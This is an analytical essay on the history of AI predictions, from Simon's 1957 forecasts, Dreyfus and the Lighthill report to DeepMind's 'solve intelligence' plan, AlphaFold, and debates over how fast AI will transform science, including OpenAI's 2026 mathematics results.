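Simon divided problems into two kinds. A *well-structured* problem is one that people can state explicitly in numbers and solve with a known and practicable computation. Every other problem is *ill-structured*, and he gave three ways this can happen. The essential variables may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. The goal may be vague, as when somebody judges the quality of a school system. Or there may be no practical algorithm. He told his hosts that operations research had done more for the factory manager and the scheduling clerk than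 for the vice-president, because most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured.

Simon then announced that computers could begin to solve such problems by using heuristics, though he warned that successful examples were "still very few". His list, excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, includes the Logic Theorist, which found proofs, and a program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another program designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and Simon believed it used Palestrina's counterpoint.

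From these he drew four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

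He followed the four predictions with a much broader claim that, unlike them, had no deadline. He said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, was unimpressed by the forecast. His *Letter to the Editor* (Bellman, 1958) offered would-be forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in another *Letter to the Editor*. They took him to mean that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge.

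### From a few programs to every problem

Simon told his audience that he could not give the detailed evidence for his assertions, so a reader has to piece the argument together. It seems to run like this:

1. Programs can now find proofs and play checkers, although nobody has a practical algorithm for either.
2. They do so with heuristics like those that people use.
3. People use heuristics of the same kind on all ill-structured problems, including an executive's.
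4. So programs will be able to handle all ill-structured problems, and because research is moving quickly, they will do so before long.

The first two steps had some support in 1957. The argument fails when it moves from proofs and checkers to the executive's problems. This is hard to see because Simon defined "ill-structured" only as "not well-structured", so the term covered problems with little in common. Proving a theorem in logic counts as ill-structured because it involves symbols and lacks a practical algorithm. But its goal is exact, since a simple program can check whether a proof is valid. Checkers and designing a motor to a specification have equally exact goals. Even when the ILLIAC composed music, it followed rules, and it was a human listener who found the result interesting.

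None of these programs had to deal with a vague goal, which is the main difficulty in writing a sick-leave policy. The executive has to decide what the policy is for, and whose complaints matter, before anyone can search for the right words. The programs showed that heuristics can replace an algorithm once somebody has set the goal. That was a discovery, but it was not evidence about most of the problems Simon had told his hosts they were neglecting.

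The argument from speed is also weak. The list of programs had grown quickly in two or three years, but people had written each program separately for one subject. More programs of this sort would increase the number of tasks computers could do without making any single program broader.

### What became of the four predictions

The ten years ended in November 1967, and none of the four predictions had clearly come true.

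Of the 1957 predictions, the one about chess has the clearest date of fulfilment. In 1968 McCarthy told David Levy, then the chess champion of Scotland, that a program would be able to beat him within ten years, and Levy bet that none would. Levy won the bet by beating a program called CHESS 4.7 in Toronto in 1978, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. Programs became able to defeat some of the top players in the late 1980s. On 11 May 1997, the date given in Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty-nine and a half years after Simon predicted it would take ten.

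When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what "discover" means. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, but they had devised the proof themselves, and the conjecture was over a century old. A better candidate is the 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. A program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found the proof, though a person had thought of the question. Later programs have done much more.

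The music prediction can't be given an exact date of fulfilment, because Simon did not say which critics had to be convinced, or how many. In 1997, thirty years after the deadline, an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program EMI for genuine Bach. A generous judge might count that as fulfilling the prediction.

The prediction about psychology got the direction of change right. By the early 1970s, even critics of AI agreed that computer models had given psychologists new ways of thinking. But most psychological theories had not taken the form of programs by 1967, and they have not since.

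Simon was wrong about when computers would play championship chess but right that they could. Anyone who concluded in 1967 that they never would made a worse mistake. Simon went further in a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. He called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons.

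The chess prediction took four times as long to come true as the ten years Simon had forecast, which would have mattered to anyone who had planned a budget around it. His reasons did not hold up well either. He had expected progress from selective search of the kind people use, but Deep Blue won largely by examining around 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess. In a talk covered by the Los Angeles Times (2005), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, recalled that chess had attracted researchers because it was difficult, there were human experts to learn from, and a rating scale let them judge their progress. Some other tasks, such as writing a sick-leave policy, have no such scale.

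### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

In 1965, before the ten years were up, RAND issued *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked the reasoning behind such forecasts. Dreyfus found the same sequence of events in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers succeeded early on simple tasks and made large claims, then met unexpected difficulties, and disappointment followed.

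He explained this by arguing that people don't think the way the programs worked. A chess master first notices that some part of the board looks promising, and counts out moves only there. People understand language in a similar way. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the example "The box was in the pen", in which anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens takes "pen" to mean a playpen, without considering a writing pen. If the early programs had succeeded on tasks that hardly needed these abilities, their success was a poor guide to how they would do on tasks that did.

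Dreyfus later called the mistake the *first-step fallacy*, developing an idea of Bar-Hillel's. The fallacy is to assume that a first success puts researchers on a continuous path to full intelligence, so that every improvement, however small, brings them nearer. By that standard, he wrote in 1965, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The climber is closer to the moon, but he has no reason to think that more climbing will get him there.

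Simon's extrapolation from a handful of programs to every human problem fits this description well. But some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and airliners followed. Knowing about the fallacy does not help anyone tell beforehand which first steps will succeed in this way.

AI researchers replied angrily. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal in 1968 with the subtitle *A Budget of Fallacies*. Dreyfus had reported in his paper that a ten-year-old novice had beaten an early chess program. In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus answered that he had been describing the programs of the time and had never said that a computer could not beat him. The game did little to weaken his argument about how people think, but it showed that descriptions of what programs could not do might quickly go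 out of date.

A more serious objection is that a person who answers "not soon" to every question about AI may be right for decades without understanding anything. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested five well-known predictions against what happened. They defend Dreyfus on this point because he gave specific reasons, such as the ambiguity of language and the importance of context, that turned out to be largely correct. But they think he took his conclusions too far when he suggested that digital computers might be close to their limit and recommended thinking about non-digital machines instead.

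### Why the experts did worse than the outsider

The Dartmouth proposal, another of the five cases, was mostly wrong, while Dreyfus's paper ten years later was mostly right. Armstrong and colleagues argue that, by any reasonable standard available in 1955, the proposal should have been the more reliable of the two. The proposers had built machines, developed the relevant mathematics and divided the problem into sensible parts, whereas Dreyfus had no background in AI and was rude about those who did.

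Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the proposers were so confident partly because they were used to solving hard problems by making a simple model and improving it until it worked. Computers were also already doing mathematics that only highly trained people could do, so it was reasonable to suppose that understanding English, which any child manages, would be no harder. Researchers learned only later that what people find easy is often very difficult for a machine. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody predicting the first intelligent machine has either advantage.

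The verdict on Dartmouth seems somewhat harsh. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected to build an AI on it was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. But the proposal acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and too small, and it promised only progress on "one or more" problems. A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of the same analysis, argued instead that because the proposal specified a task, a staff and a schedule, it should be compared with other ambitious research projects, and that people could have doubted it on that basis at the time.

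Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish *grind* from *insight*. Grind is progress that comes from applying more work and resources, and people can forecast it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea and is much harder to predict. But even experts may not know which one a problem needs. In the 1970s, McCarthy thought master-level chess would probably have to wait for an insight into how to give programs general patterns of play, but a great deal of grind turned out to be enough.

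Optimistic forecasts continued after the 1967 deadline passed. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky said the journalist had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed, but it is still what *Life* told its readers to expect.

### The Lighthill report

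In Britain the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. Researchers at Edinburgh were also pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, spent two months reading about AI and corresponding with people who worked in it. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey the following year together with comments from others. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains opposing views on whether the central part of the field was worth supporting.

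Lighthill sorted AI research by purpose. Category A, *advanced automation*, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C used computers to study the nervous systems of people and animals. Category B, which he called *building robots*, was supposed to bridge the two. He used "robot" for any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that stacked imaginary blocks was a robot. He found respectable progress in automation and in the study of the nervous system, although less than people had hoped. He found very little progress in building robots, and he argued that without this bridge AI was not a single field.

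The forecasts had not become more cautious. Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill suggested comparing past predictions with what had been achieved before believing new ones.

Lighthill named one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. If a program stores ten facts and must combine the right five to answer a question, there are 252 possible combinations, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under a millisecond. With a thousand facts, there are about 8 trillion combinations of five, and the search takes 95 days. With ten thousand facts, it takes 26,000 years. If the answer depends on ten facts out of a thousand, the search takes about 8 billion years, or 8 million on a computer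 a thousand times faster.

Lighthill thought this was why methods that worked on puzzles and toy blocks failed when researchers tried to extend them. A program can avoid the explosion if it has a guide to which combinations are worth trying, but people had provided that guide in the successful programs he examined. He praised DENDRAL, which inferred a molecule's structure from the masses of its fragments, as measured by a mass spectrometer. DENDRAL did well because its designers had put a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. Chess programs played at the level of an experienced club amateur, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formula for evaluating positions. General problem-solving programs had interested psychologists, but their performance on actual problems had "always been disappointing". He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as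 ever".

The best evidence against Lighthill's view was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which obeyed commands and answered questions in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it enough to add a postscript about it. But he noted that a large computer could barely hold a slow conversation about this very small world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent researchers from extending the method to a much larger one.

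### The replies and the televised debate

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered that the B stood for basic research. Its purpose was to discover what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they had industrial uses or existed in the brain. He argued that the failure of the wilder forecasts did not reduce the value of what researchers had achieved. They had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, he wrote, and nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would overcome it in programs with a great deal of knowledge. But he conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics.

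In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy also said that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and the 1955 proposal he helped write supports him. He was harder on his colleagues than Sutherland was. He wrote that every now and then an AI scientist gets an idea for a general scheme that will work on any problem once the machine has the knowledge a person has about it. GPS was his first example. He said that belief in such schemes had led to published predictions of when computers would reach certain levels of performance, and that the inventors had been mistaken. He thought one such scheme would most likely succeed eventually, but he wanted future inventors to express their hopes more cautiously.

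McCarthy's testimony is useful because he knew the people involved and said outright that belief in a general method had caused the dated forecasts, but he did not cite a particular prediction. Simon's 1957 lecture relied on the Logic Theorist and other specialised programs, so it is not clear that the idea of GPS led to its four predictions.

All three men agreed that no general-purpose program existed and that programs needed a lot of knowledge to do well. They disagreed about whether a program could ever acquire that knowledge on its own. Lighthill reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect the twentieth century to produce broad systems that learned or organised themselves and had a large store of knowledge. That forecast was correct, and he refused to speculate about anything later. His argument from the combinatorial explosion rules out blind search, but it does not show,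 as he wanted it to, that only people can supply the guidance. It does not apply to a program that learns from examples which combinations to try. Lighthill doubted such programs because the ones he knew of learned very little.

In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a page from the University of Edinburgh, lists the speakers as Lighthill, McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and Donald Michie, who led the work on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. McCarthy's notes, SAILDART's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He complained that Lighthill had not recognised this view even as something to refute. If that is AI's aim, a robot with no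 practical use could still be a good experiment.

Michie could point to Freddy, the Edinburgh robot, which used a television camera and a mechanical hand to pick the parts of a toy out of a heap and put them together. Its operators could teach it to assemble a different toy without rebuilding it. Freddy was general-purpose in much the same modest sense as GPS, since one mechanism served for several tasks and a person prepared it for each. Lighthill was denying the possibility of a much more general robot, one that could cope with whatever it met, and Freddy was not evidence that anyone could build one.

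### The effect on British funding

According to the editors who put it online, the *Lighthill Report* provoked a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade among the British academic establishment, including the body that funded the research. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a meeting in September 1982. The meeting's findings became part of the Alvey programme, a national effort in computing.

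Lighthill may not have been the original cause of British AI's decline, although the timing fits the usual story that his report stopped it. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council had steered him before he wrote his supposedly independent report, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), which draws on that work, mentions the council's concern about costs. If the council was already reluctant to spend, the report gave it a respectable reason not to. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. He was therefore unlikely to approve of a category that he had himself defined by its lack of a practical use. Funding for AI also fell in the United States at about the same time, partly because Congress wanted the Defense Department to pay only for research with a military purpose.

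### Knowledge of one field

At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had started the DENDRAL project in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. He concluded from it that a program's power depends much more on what it knows about its subject than on how it reasons. Programs built on this principle became known as *expert systems*. A typical one has a set of rules, which its designers get by interviewing specialists, and an *inference engine*, which applies the rules to a case.

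MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend drugs. In an evaluation published in 1979, specialists who did not know which recommendations came from the program judged its recommendations for ten meningitis cases acceptable about two thirds of the time, slightly more often than those of any Stanford doctor in the comparison. In 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation began using another expert system, XCON, to work out which components each customer's computer needed. Hospitals and companies paid people to do these difficult jobs, and neither GPS nor Winograd's program had done anything comparable.

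The designers got these results by giving up breadth. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that if someone told MYCIN about a patient with cholera, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the course was finished. The program had rules about bacteria and drugs, but none that accounted for a patient dying during treatment.

MYCIN's developers later removed its medical rules and kept the inference engine, which they named EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". Other people added rules about different subjects, and one of the resulting programs interpreted lung function tests. EMYCIN was general in the sense that Newell, Shaw and Simon had claimed for GPS, but it could do nothing until somebody had spent months finding out what an expert knew.

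## DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence and then everything else

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build machines that would acquire their own knowledge, unlike EMYCIN. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist, and Legg had worked on a mathematical measure of machine intelligence. In a conversation at Stanford University published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the business plan they took to investors was "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He said the investors were "quite confused", but the founders were serious about the plan.

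By solving intelligence he meant building AGI, so the second step is the instrumental claim.

### The last invention

The British statistician Irving John Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, made a similar claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs as follows:

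1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

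Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

The second step follows from Good's definition, but the third needs an assumption about how hard each improvement is. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth takes 512 years. Good called the explosion unquestionable but didn't show which case applies.

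The last step in Good's argument goes from designing machines to inventing anything. If a machine thinks better than any chemist, it can propose better drugs, but someone still has to test whether they work in patients. DeepMind's plan does not need an intelligence explosion, since an AGI that stayed at the human level could still be a useful tool. But the plan shares Good's assumption that better thinking is the main thing inventors lack.

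### How the wording changed

The founders' 2010 pitch is known mainly from Hassabis's later accounts. By 2015, a year after Google bought the company, he was using the two-part formula in public. IBTimes UK reported a talk in which he compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said its mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", using general-purpose learning machines. In February 2016 he told the *Guardian* that DeepMind was working on "potentially a meta-solution to any problem".

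The company's later descriptions of itself were more restrained. Hassabis (2019) wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* that its mission was to "unlock answers to the world's biggest questions by understanding and recreating intelligence itself". This version puts the questions before intelligence and drops "everything else". The company became Google DeepMind after a merger in 2023. Its undated history of the laboratory leaves out the slogan and says AI "could" advance science and improve billions of lives.

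Hassabis never gave up the original statement. At Stanford in 2026 he said the company might go back to using it. That October he repeated it to the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

The meaning of "everything else" has changed more than the wording of the plan. Hassabis said at Stanford that he had originally meant the big questions in science, "all of them", along with medicine, and that the phrase now covers much more, including productivity. This matters because a discovery can settle a question about the nature of time, but solving a problem like climate change also depends on what governments and companies are willing to do.

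### What the plan assumes

The plan depends on three premises. The first is that intelligence is a single thing that people can build, rather than a collection of separate skills. The second is that it transfers, so a system that can learn one field can learn others. The third is that the remaining problems are unsolved mainly for lack of intelligence.

Hassabis cites the human brain as evidence that general intelligence can be built. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, an interview by a Google colleague, he calls the brain the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, and defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He also compares the brain to a Turing machine that could in theory learn anything computable, as he had in a public quarrel with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025. This comparison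 supports his claim less than it seems to, because a universal machine still needs a program. The brain is evidence that some physical system can do physics, write poetry and run a shop, but not that one method of learning accounts for all three.

### From Pong to MuZero

DeepMind began with Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s. Its program DQN used *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards, much as Turing had proposed for his child machine. DQN combined this with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that can learn to find patterns in data.

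For each screen s and each joystick move a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future score it expects if it makes that move and then plays well, with later points counting for slightly less. After the move, the program sees the points it gained, r, and the next screen, s′. It then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where a′ ranges over the moves available on the next screen and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later points. At first this mostly means correcting one bad guess with another. But the points are real, and over many games their effect spreads back to the moves that led to them.

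Hassabis told his Stanford audience that for months the program could not win a point at Pong, a bat-and-ball game. It received about 20,000 pixels, without being told which ones were the ball, and lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent. He wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the full results in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). DQN learned 49 games with the same settings and reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge because a player must do many things correctly before earning any points, which left DQN with no reward to learn from.

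DQN was a general method in the sense that Newell, Shaw and Simon had used, and it needed much less help than GPS. But DeepMind trained a fresh network for each game, so nothing learned in Pong carried over to the other 48. DQN also learned slowly. It trained for the equivalent of about 38 days on each game, while the human tester practiced for about two hours.

DeepMind's next landmark was AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, which has about 10^170 possible positions. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could concentrate its search on a few lines of play. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that experts first took for a mistake. AlphaGo learned most of the guidance for its search from examples and from playing against itself,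 whereas Lighthill had argued in 1973 that people would have to supply the guidance a program needs to escape the combinatorial explosion.

DeepMind then built systems that relied less on human knowledge. AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. MuZero, announced in 2019, learned the same three games and the Atari games without being given the rules, by building its own model of what would follow from each move.

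| Program | Subjects | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | puzzles, logic, trigonometry | objects, operators and a ranking of differences |
| DQN | 49 Atari games | the screen, the possible moves and the score |
| AlphaGo | Go | the rules and about 30 million positions from human games |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | the rules |
| MuZero | Go, chess, shogi, Atari games | the possible moves and the result or score |

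The series is good evidence that one learning method can work on different subjects, but weaker evidence that intelligence itself transfers, because DeepMind trained each program from scratch for each game, and what a program learned about chess did not help it with Go. Every subject was a game with a score or a winner, which a program could easily play millions of times. Nobody can try out a sick-leave policy, Simon's example of an ill-structured problem, millions of times to see which version works best.

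### AlphaFold and the order of the two steps

Hassabis said that DeepMind started the AlphaFold project as soon as the team returned from the match in Seoul. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had spent some fifty years trying to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. An average protein could in principle fold in about 10^300 ways, which is far too many to try them all.

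AlphaFold 2 solved protein structure prediction well enough for most practical purposes. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind then predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins and published them online for free. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, which is the best evidence so far that the second step of the plan, solving everything else, was credible.

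However, AlphaFold is poor evidence that solving intelligence comes first and everything else follows. Hassabis calls it "a specialized hybrid system", and its designers built in knowledge of biology rather than starting with a general intelligence. For example, the program compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded shape. AlphaFold also learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades with X-rays and electron microscopes. DeepMind's researchers did most of the transfer between fields themselves, by applying ideas from Go to proteins.

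Hassabis told Manyika that when he chooses such problems, he looks for a huge space of possibilities, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein folding and Go both meet these conditions, and he believes many other problems do too, including nuclear fusion, weather and the design of materials. But these are conditions for today's methods, and "everything else" includes many problems that fail at least one of them. For example, there is no agreed objective for working out how consciousness arises, and there may be very little data on a rare disease.

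At Stanford he said that, given a magic wand, he would have developed AGI slowly in a research institution, perhaps ten years later than now seems likely. Meanwhile, scientists would have used parts of the technology to build specialised systems that cured diseases. If that was possible, science did not have to wait for intelligence to be solved, and AlphaFold shows that at least some scientific problems could be solved first. A defender of the plan can reply that specialised systems need a team of experts for every problem and that only AGI would remove this limit, but DeepMind has not tested this claim.

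### Whether intelligence is what is missing

The most careful defence of the premise about unsolved problems comes from a competitor, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asked what a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve, meaning millions of copies of a system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He argued that the useful question is how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else the task requires. He rejected both the idea that such a "country" would transform the world in days and the idea that it would make little difference.

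Amodei listed five things that can hold intelligence back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics, where more intelligence can't replace a larger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits can get in the way, as can many people's distrust of new technology. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. He expected intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by inventing better experiments, but he thought others were permanent.

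He estimated that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress, and that talented researchers make them repeatedly. This suggests that skill is scarce and that more of it would produce more discoveries. He therefore thought it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. He was less confident about poverty, where corruption and other human constraints matter more.

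A tenfold acceleration is hard to achieve if any part of the process stays slow. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says that it takes about ten years on average to get from a biological target to a drug ready for the market, and that only about 10 per cent of candidates succeed. If tests in people took six of those ten years, a machine that did everything else instantly would make the process less than twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the tests to a year. Amodei anticipated this objection, arguing that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit, and that better drugs would show their effects sooner. This is plausible for a drug that shrinks tumours in weeks, but less so for one meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, because healthy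 people have to grow older before anyone can tell whether it worked.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main obstacles come after an AI method is invented, in developing products that use it and in getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage moves at its own pace, and a better method does little to speed up the others. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, the slowness is partly deliberate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the American software company Epic, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already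 prescribed antibiotics. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

Both sides accept that tests, institutions and habits slow progress. They disagree about whether a much more capable machine would overcome these limits in years or remain bound by them for decades. The examples of electricity and CRISPR can't settle this, because neither technology could reason about the obstacles it faced. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence about how technologies have spread so far. Amodei's figures are informed guesses, as he acknowledged, but his argument about scarce talent gives a reason to expect at least discoveries to come faster.

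Isomorphic Labs offers a direct test. Alphabet, Google's parent, created the drug company in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, and Hassabis leads it. In February 2026 it had 17 drug programmes, and Hassabis hoped to move towards clinical trials by the end of the year. It raised 2.1 billion dollars in May. In October its drug candidates had not yet reached clinical trials, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Five years without a trial is not a failure by the industry's standards, but the company has yet to achieve the reduction from years to months that Hassabis hopes for. He told the Stanford audience that there should be twenty AlphaFolds, and that the industry has "got to stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer".

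### Mathematics, where only thinking is needed

Mathematics should be the easiest case for DeepMind's plan. Proving a theorem requires no patients, laboratories or permission, so a lack of intelligence is a more plausible reason for a problem to remain unsolved in mathematics than in any other field.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts of results from a model the company had not released. They covered 372 groups of problems, in fields from geometry to computer science. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says most results came from one prompt to one AI agent,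 as reported in Dent (2026), *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

If most of the results hold up, they are stronger evidence of transfer than anything in DeepMind's record in games, because one model worked across many branches of mathematics without a separate version for each. It is still uncertain how many do. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used by the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others to correct proofs, hypotheses and citations. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

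The most reliable check is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model succeeds or on what kinds of problem.

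Even a verified proof can leave doubt about what it proves. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, in which case the computer checked a different proof from the one in the paper.

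On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It described the result as part of another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit objected that the official problem statement specifically excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results about the theory's properties, which OpenAI had not supplied. Physicists had by then compared the Lean code for this result with the manuscript's written claims, but in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) Woit calls their assessments of OpenAI's wider claims about particle physics highly incomplete.

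In mathematics, the field where thinking matters most, the shortage has moved from finding proofs to understanding them. A mathematician can wait months for an expert to read one difficult paper, and OpenAI released 722 in a day. Lean reduces this work, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. This supports Amodei's way of putting the question, because more intelligence produced more results until something else ran short, in this case the attention of people able to judge them.

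The origin of the solution's ideas is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The solution may be equally sound either way, but if the allegation is true, the model helped finish work that people had begun, which is less than the plan promises.

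### What Hassabis expects, and when

Hassabis became Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026 and stopped running DeepMind day to day. His predicted dates for AGI had been getting earlier for most of a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away. At Stanford he said it would arrive around 2030, give or take a year, and in October he said it was two to three years away. In ten months his range moved from between late 2030 and late 2035 to between late 2028 and late 2029. Exactly how his forecasts changed is uncertain, because news outlets give different versions of the earlier ones.

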